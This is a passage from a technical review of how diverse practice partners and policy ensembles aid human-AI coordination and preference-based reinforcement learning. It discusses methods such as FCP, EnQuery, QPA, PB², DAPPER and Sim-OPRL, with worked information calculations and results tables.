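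Strouse and colleagues then recruited 114 people online to play with the agents. Each person played with agents from every training method and said which of their last two partners they preferred. People delivered more soups with FCP agents, and preferred them as partners, compared with agents trained with copies of themselves, as a group, or with a model that imitates humans. This is strong evidence for the method as a whole, although it comes from one game with five kitchens.

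### Which differences between partners matter

Other methods reward the practice partners for differing. *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* rewards the randomness of each partner's actions as well as differences between partners. TrajeDi, which Lupu and colleagues introduced in *Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021), rewards differences between trajectories. Both kinds of reward are based on what the partners do, but the agent in training has to learn how to respond.

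Suppose an agent and a partner walk towards each other in a corridor for ten steps, and passing without a collision earns a reward of 1. Partner A keeps left and whistles at every step. Partner B keeps left in silence. Partner C is also silent and differs from B only by moving to the right at one step. If whistling counts as part of an action, the average action distance is 1 between A and B, but only 0.1 between B and C. A distance between whole trajectories gives both pairs the maximum value of 1.

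The agent should respond to A and B in the same way. If it practises only with those two, it learns to keep to one side and collides with C. If it practises with B and C instead, it has to watch which way its partner moves.

A more relevant measure is the return that an agent loses when it has prepared for the wrong partner. Let $J(\pi,j)$ be the return of policy $\pi$ with partner $j$, and let $b_i$ be the best response to partner $i$. The loss is

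$$L(i,j)=J(b_j,j)-J(b_i,j).$$

If a collision earns 0, this is 0 between A and B and 1 between B and C. It could also explain why FCP's early versions were so useful. An agent that has practised only with skilled cooks learns to share the work but never learns to deliver soup alone. It needs that skill with an untrained cook, which leaves all the work to its partner and may stand in the way. A useless policy can therefore be a valuable practice partner, even though it adds nothing to a mixture for rock-paper-scissors.

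Superficial variety can still have some use. A neural network trained only with silent partners may react strangely to whistling. Training with A would teach it to ignore the sound, but not any new way to pass.

A large loss $L(i,j)$ isn't enough to make a partner useful either. A partner that doesn't move until the agent has turned round three times scores highly on this measure, because no other partner requires that response. But practising with it would hardly prepare the agent for people, who don't behave like that. The best practice partners differ in the responses they require and also resemble someone the agent might meet, so tests with people, or at least with records of human play, remain necessary.

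## Do diverse policies help people state their preferences?

The householder whose child is asleep beside the left corridor wants the robot to go right. Few people could write a reward function that covers every such wish, but most can watch two trajectories and pick the better one. Preference-based reinforcement learning, also called reinforcement learning from human feedback, learns from these choices:

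1. The current policy produces trajectories.
2. A person compares two trajectories, or short segments of them, and picks one.
3. A neural network called the reward model learns to predict the person's choices.
4. The policy trains on the rewards that this model assigns, and the process returns to step 1.

Most methods connect rewards to choices with the Bradley-Terry model. Let $\hat R(\tau)$ be the total reward that the reward model assigns along trajectory $\tau$. The predicted probability that the person prefers $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$ is

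$$P(\tau_1\succ\tau_2)=\frac{e^{\hat R(\tau_1)}}{e^{\hat R(\tau_1)}+e^{\hat R(\tau_2)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{\hat R(\tau_2)-\hat R(\tau_1)}}.$$

If the totals are equal, the prediction is 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded answers as probable as possible.

### When both trajectories look the same

Suppose the person's first few answers happen to favour the left corridor, and the policy then learns to go left 99% of the time. Two of its episodes use different corridors only about 2% of the time, so nearly all further questions compare two walks down the left corridor. If the early answers were mistakes, the person rarely gets a chance to correct them. With an ensemble of one policy that always goes left and one that always goes right, the person compares the two corridors in every question that pits one policy against the other.

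*DAPPER* (Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem policy bias. Each new policy continues from the last one, so its behaviour changes only gradually even when the reward model changes a lot. The extreme case is a deterministic policy, which produces the same trajectory twice from the same start (de Heuvel, Seiler and Bennewitz, 2024, *EnQuery*). Starting the two trajectories in different places avoids identical pairs, but then the person has to compare two situations as well as two behaviours.

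Many methods also train several reward models on the same answers and ask about the pair of trajectories on which the models' predictions differ most. The literature calls these models an ensemble too, but their disagreement is used to choose questions about existing trajectories. If every stored trajectory goes left, no selection rule can produce a question about the right-hand corridor. Diverse policies can make such a question possible by generating new trajectories.

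### How much one answer can reveal

*Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) assumes that a trajectory's reward is a weighted sum of its features, $w\cdot\phi(\tau)$. The answer to a question comparing two trajectories then depends only on $w\cdot\psi$, where $\psi=\phi(\tau_1)-\phi(\tau_2)$ is the difference between their features.

Suppose there is one feature, such as how far to the right the robot drives, and its weight is either $+1$ or $-1$, with equal probability. Before the answer, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about the weight. With Bradley-Terry answers, the expected information in one answer is

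$$I=1-H\!\left(\frac{1}{1+e^{-\psi}}\right),\qquad H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

The table gives this value for several pairs of trajectories. In the last row, the second trajectory also includes a collision, which has a known penalty of 5. The formula for that row is slightly longer because the two answers are no longer equally likely.

| Difference between the trajectories | First preferred if the weight is +1 | First preferred if the weight is −1 | Information |
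|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 in the feature | 52.5% | 47.5% | 0.002 bits |
| 2 in the feature | 88.1% | 11.9% | 0.47 bits |
| 2 in an irrelevant feature only | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| 2 in the feature, plus a collision | 99.9% | 95.3% | 0.02 bits |

At least 260 answers about pairs that differ by 0.1 are needed to provide as much information as one answer about a pair that differs by 2, so diverse policies can greatly reduce the number of questions. But a pair that differs only in an irrelevant feature is useless, even if it has a high diversity score because the score includes that feature. The pair with the collision is the easiest to judge, since the person picks the first trajectory about 98% of the time, but the answer provides very little information about the unknown weight.

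Variety among the questions also matters. Two questions about different unknown features, each with a difference of 2, yield 0.95 bits of information in total, while asking the same question twice yields only 0.69 bits, even if the person's errors are independent. Bıyık and Sadigh ask ten questions at a time, so they try to avoid near-duplicates. One of their methods starts with 200 promising questions, finds the two most similar, drops the less informative one, and repeats until ten remain. But their convergence guarantee applies equally to a method that ignores duplicates, because the proof relies only on the best question in each batch.

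### Different routes between the same two points

EnQuery trains four policies to drive a robot past a standing person by different routes. All four begin as copies of one trained policy. In further training, member $i$ gets a bonus proportional to

$$\alpha(d)\sum_{j\ne i}\|a_i-a_j\|^2,$$

where $a_i$ is the action it takes in the current state and $d$ is the distance to the goal. The factor $\alpha(d)$ shrinks as the robot approaches the goal, so the routes can spread out on the way and meet again at the end. Each question shows two members' routes through the same scene, which leaves only the route for the person to judge.

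The bonus rewards different actions, whether or not they produce sensible routes. Some members drove in loops, so de Heuvel and colleagues penalized members for crossing their own paths. The success rate fell rapidly when the weight on the bonus exceeded about 0.07, just above the 0.0625 they used.

A simple rule answered the questions in place of a person, always preferring the route that kept further from the human. When few questions were asked, EnQuery's policies followed this preference better than those from a standard method. The standard method compares random four-second segments from a single policy, so one segment may show the robot squeezing past someone while the other shows it crossing an empty floor. EnQuery compares whole routes through the same scene, and it takes them from diverse policies. Varying only the weight on the diversity bonus would show how much of the gain comes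 from diversity.

In a later experiment, *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback* (de Heuvel, Marta and colleagues, 2025) used four EnQuery policies to generate 500 questions for people to answer. Each of 31 participants answered 25 of them three times, once in virtual reality, once with videos from above and once with first-person videos, which gave 2,325 answers.

Although the routes were visibly different, people who saw the same pair in two interfaces gave the same answer only 67% to 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement would be about this high if each answer matched a stable preference about 80% of the time, with independent errors. Nobody answered the same question twice in one interface, so it's unclear how much of the disagreement came from the interfaces and how much from ordinary inconsistency.

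The robot's average minimum distance from the human was 1.33 metres with a policy trained on the virtual-reality answers, 1.25 metres with one trained without preferences, and 1.20 metres with one trained on answers to the overhead videos. The choice of interface can therefore affect a robot's behaviour. Every participant compared routes from the same diverse ensemble, so these results are not evidence that diverse policies helped.

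### Questions the current policy can use

An informative answer may not help training. In *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) give the example of a robot that is learning to pick up blocks while its overseer answers questions about not harming people. The answers improve the reward model but don't help the robot learn to grasp a block.

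Hu and colleagues looked for this problem in PEBBLE, a preference-based method that stores its past experience, on a task where the agent had to cross a square to reach a goal. Whether they chose questions at random or by disagreement between reward models, the questions typically concerned places that the current policy was unlikely to visit. Asking only about the most recent trajectories worked much better. The resulting reward model could differ from the true reward, but it helped because it clearly penalised detours along the paths the agent was taking. The mismatch between questions and the current policy may explain why elaborate ways of selecting questions have often done little better than random selection in earlier work.

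Their method, QPA (Query-Policy Alignment), therefore limits questions to recent behaviour. On simulated walking and running tasks, performance fell when they set aside 20% or 50% of the questions for trajectories from the whole store of past behaviour, to explore more widely. But many of those trajectories came from earlier, less skilled versions of the same policy. The experiment is evidence against asking about outdated behaviour, but it does not show whether comparing several skilled, up-to-date policies would help.

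Asking only about what the current policy does is also risky, because its behaviour depends on the reward model. If mistaken answers have led the model to assign a low reward to the right-hand corridor, all the policy's recent trajectories go left. An answer about the right-hand corridor would then be especially valuable, because it could change the policy's route. Questions about behaviour close to the current policy's are best for refining an approach that is roughly correct, but they can miss a better one.

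### Staying close while behaving differently

*PB²* (Driss, Davey and Akrour, 2025) tries to avoid both problems with an ensemble of three policies that share one reward model. One policy, the anchor, maximises the learned reward, as QPA's policy does. The other two also get a DIAYN-style reward for visiting states that distinguish them from the rest of the ensemble, but only while their return under the reward model is at least 90% of the anchor's. Each question pairs recent segments from different policies.

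After each round of answers, PB² copies the anchor's networks into the other two members and pauses the diversity reward, usually for 5,000 steps. This lets all three adapt to the new reward model before they diverge again. Performance dropped noticeably without the copying.

The 90% rule makes the questions more useful because it selects members that behave differently but get similar scores from the reward model. If the person strongly prefers one of them, the reward model's scores were wrong in a way that matters.

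A simulated person gave all the answers in these experiments, picking the trajectory with the higher true return. The table shows mean returns, with standard deviations over five runs, for two navigation tasks with very few answers. In the last column, each of three policies trains on its own reward model, with no diversity reward.

| Task | Answers | PB² | QPA | Separate reward models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
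| Open square | 4 | −211 ± 59 | −406 ± 165 | −321 ± 95 |
| Open square | 6 | −141 ± 49 | −285 ± 160 | −168 ± 46 |
| Open square | 10 | −127 ± 19 | −112 ± 24 | −116 ± 14 |
| Maze | 8 | 19 ± 4 | 31 ± 37 | 30 ± 57 |
| Maze | 12 | 85 ± 45 | 64 ± 55 | 73 ± 26 |
| Maze | 20 | 146 ± 29 | 111 ± 14 | 107 ± 75 |

PB² did best in the open square with four or six answers, but its advantage had disappeared by ten. In the maze, it was behind at first but ahead by the end. In one maze run, QPA was still in a poor region after 20 answers, while one of PB²'s members found a better path after 12 answers and the others had followed it by 16. The runs vary so much that most of the differences in the table are uncertain.

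Disagreement between reward models may be enough to produce useful variety in behaviour in some tasks. In the open square, policies with separate reward models had a clearly better average than QPA when given four or six answers, and with six they came close to PB². On the walking and running tasks, they did about as well as QPA. That result fits Driss and colleagues' argument that separate reward models produce little variety because they quickly become alike when they train on the same answers.

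The walking and running tasks used between 100 and 1,000 answers from a simulated person. PB² and QPA did about equally well when this person always identified the better of two trajectories. In another test, the person answered at random whenever the two trajectories' returns differed by less than 10% of the larger one. PB² still reached a return of about 750 on one walking task, while QPA fell to about 400. Diversity seems to help here mainly by producing pairs that are easier to judge.

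A test of the diversity weight on the same walking task supports this. Weights of 0.1 to 0.25 gave the best results, and weights of 0 and 1 did worse. A weight of 0 still leaves three policies, so the gain doesn't come from their number alone.

However, the simulated person's difficulty in choosing depends only on the true return. Always-left and always-right have the same return, so the simulated person would choose between them at random, even if they look very different. A real person can easily see the difference and may care a great deal which one the robot follows. Conversely, two gaits may differ in speed by more than 10% and still look the same in a short video.

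### Learning which pairs people can judge

DAPPER (Discriminability-Aware Policy-to-Policy Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning) lets people answer "can't decide" when they compare a pair, and it trains a discriminator on their answers to predict which pairs will get that response. PB²'s discriminator instead predicts which member visited a state, which doesn't show whether a person would prefer one member's behaviour to another's.

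In each round, DAPPER trains a new policy from scratch, giving 40% of the weight to the reward model and 60% to how easy it should be to judge the new policy against earlier ones. It then generates ten questions that compare the new policy with earlier ones, slightly favouring pairs that look easy to judge.

Kadokawa and colleagues first tested how well people can make such judgements. Five people saw 105 pairs of videos of a four-legged robot and said which video in each pair was closer to a reference video in body height and tilt. When the two were about equally close, participants couldn't decide around 60% of the time. When the gap exceeded 0.4 on the researchers' scale, everyone could decide.

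In the main experiments, a simulated person then answered the questions, and couldn't decide when the gap was below a threshold of 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4. Each method could ask up to 2,000 questions, and DAPPER reached the target posture with the fewest. It was compared with PEBBLE, which is basic preference learning with a single policy, and SURF, which uses the reward model's high-confidence predictions to answer some of the questions. Kadokawa and colleagues estimate that DAPPER needs about a tenth as many questions as these methods, though it still needs hundreds.

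With the threshold at 0.4, the single-policy method did not reach the target. DAPPER without the reward for being easy to judge needed over three times as many questions as the full method. Both versions of DAPPER train each policy from scratch, so comparing them isolates the effect of that reward.

Kadokawa and colleagues also tried rewarding each policy for its distance from earlier ones in body height and tilt. The simulated person could then judge enough pairs, even at the highest threshold, but so much exploration made it harder to settle on the target posture. A larger distance between policies was therefore less useful than a difference people could judge.

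The set-up made learning easier because the reward model received the same features that determined the simulated answers, and the main task had only two. A real person's preferences may depend on features that the designers left out, and many of the features they included may be irrelevant. DAPPER still did better than the other methods with four and six features, but it needed more questions.

Training each new policy from scratch took 12 to 13 minutes, while a person would need about 70 seconds to answer ten questions. Even so, DAPPER reached the target in about half the total time of the single-policy method at its fastest setting.

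### Comparing policies that might be best

Sometimes the agent can't try anything new, for instance when it has to learn how to treat sepsis from hospital records. Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, propose a method for this case called Sim-OPRL. It first learns from the records how the environment responds to actions. It then chooses each question as follows:

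1. Keep every reward function that fits the answers so far reasonably well.
2. For each one, find the policy that would be best if it were correct, while avoiding situations that the records barely cover.
3. Choose the two policies whose trajectories have the highest preference uncertainty, simulate one trajectory from each, and ask which is better.

Preference uncertainty is the largest difference between the predictions of any two remaining reward functions:

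$$u(\tau_1,\tau_2)=\max_{R,R'}\big|P_R(\tau_1\succ\tau_2)-P_{R'}(\tau_1\succ\tau_2)\big|.$$

In the example with the unknown weight, the measure is 0.76 for the pair that differs by 2 in the feature, and at most 0.05 for the other three pairs. Irrelevant differences therefore add nothing to the measure, and an obvious collision adds little. ROSA and Sim-OPRL both start from several possible reward functions, but ROSA trains one policy to cover them all, while Sim-OPRL uses them to find policies worth comparing.

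Pace and colleagues prove a limit on how far the final policy's return, $J$, can fall below the best possible return, $J^*$. After $N$ answers, with probability $1-\delta$,

$$J^*-J\;\le\;\varepsilon_T+2\kappa\sqrt{\frac{c}{N}\log\frac{\mathcal N}{\delta}}.$$

Here $\varepsilon_T$ is the loss from errors in the learned model of the environment, which more answers can't reduce. $\mathcal N$ measures how many different reward functions the method considers, and $c$ is a constant. The theorem assumes that:

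- the true reward, the true dynamics and the best policy are all among those the method considers
- returns are bounded and answers follow the Bradley-Terry model
- the records cover what the best policy does
- every optimisation finds the exact solution, which training a neural network doesn't guarantee.

The factor $\kappa$ is large when the Bradley-Terry curve is nearly flat, because answers then hardly depend on small changes in reward. It is about 9.5 if returns lie between 0 and 2, but about 22,000 if they lie between 0 and 10. The theorem therefore shows how the loss shrinks with more answers, but it isn't a practical guide to how many are needed.

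The table shows how many answers each method needed in the experiments to come within 20 points of the best policy on a 100-point scale. The comparison method, a version of OPRL, also selects the pair with the highest preference uncertainty for each question, but it can choose only among recorded trajectories.

| Task | Recorded trajectories | Sim-OPRL |
|---|---|---|
| Small toy problem | 30 | 4 |
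| Grid world | 66 | 49 |
| Four rooms | 53 | 41 |
| HalfCheetah | 71 | 50 |
| Simulated sepsis treatment | 642 | 225 |

Both methods choose the most uncertain pair, so most of the difference probably comes from the trajectories available to compare. Creating new ones reduced the number of answers by 23% to 87%. The new trajectories came from policies that might be best, so this supports comparing promising alternatives rather than diversity alone. Pace and colleagues conclude, much as Hu and colleagues do, that it is more efficient to identify the best policy than to learn the whole reward function.

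### Ease, information and the final policy

Diverse policies could lead to a better final policy by making questions easier or by making each answer more informative. They could also help because several policies explore more than a single policy does and find better behaviour. The number of answers needed to reach a target reflects all three effects. So do PB²'s returns, although varying the simulated person's errors helps to isolate the effect of easier questions.

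DAPPER provides the most detailed measurements. In one experiment, the language model GPT-5 replaced the person and compared still images from the videos, answering up to 1,000 questions per run.

| Measure | DAPPER | Single policy |
|---|---|---|
| Questions without a decision | 23.6% | 46.9% |
| Correct answers among those decided | 84.7% | 61.9% |
| Smallest error in posture | 0.005 | 0.318 |

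If errors are equally likely in both directions, these figures imply that each answer provides roughly 0.29 bits of information about which trajectory is better with DAPPER, and 0.02 bits with the single policy. This estimate doesn't measure information about the reward function. In the collision example, the answer reliably identifies the better trajectory but hardly helps to determine the unknown weight.

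Another DAPPER experiment shows that easier questions aren't always more useful. When Kadokawa and colleagues made the method favour easy pairs more strongly, the simulated person could judge more of them, but DAPPER needed more questions to reach the target. The easiest pairs were too similar to one another for the reward model to learn much from them.

Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning a Universal Human Prior for Dexterous Manipulation from Human Preference*, collected preferences from people throughout. They trained ten policies for each of 20 tasks with simulated robot hands, adding a term that rewards each policy for differing from the others. Five people then compared videos and chose the more human-like movement or "not sure", giving 1,000 answers per round. After four rounds, the probability that people preferred the new behaviour to the original had risen by 22.3%.

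On an object-handover task, the diversity term raised the diversity score from 53.0 to 58.7 and left the success rate at about 85%. That comparison didn't test what the reward model learned from people's answers about the policies. A direct test would ask people the same number of questions about policies trained with and without the term. The share of "not sure" answers would measure how easy the questions were to answer, and the reward model's accuracy on new comparisons would measure what it had learned. People could then judge the final policies without knowing which set each came from.
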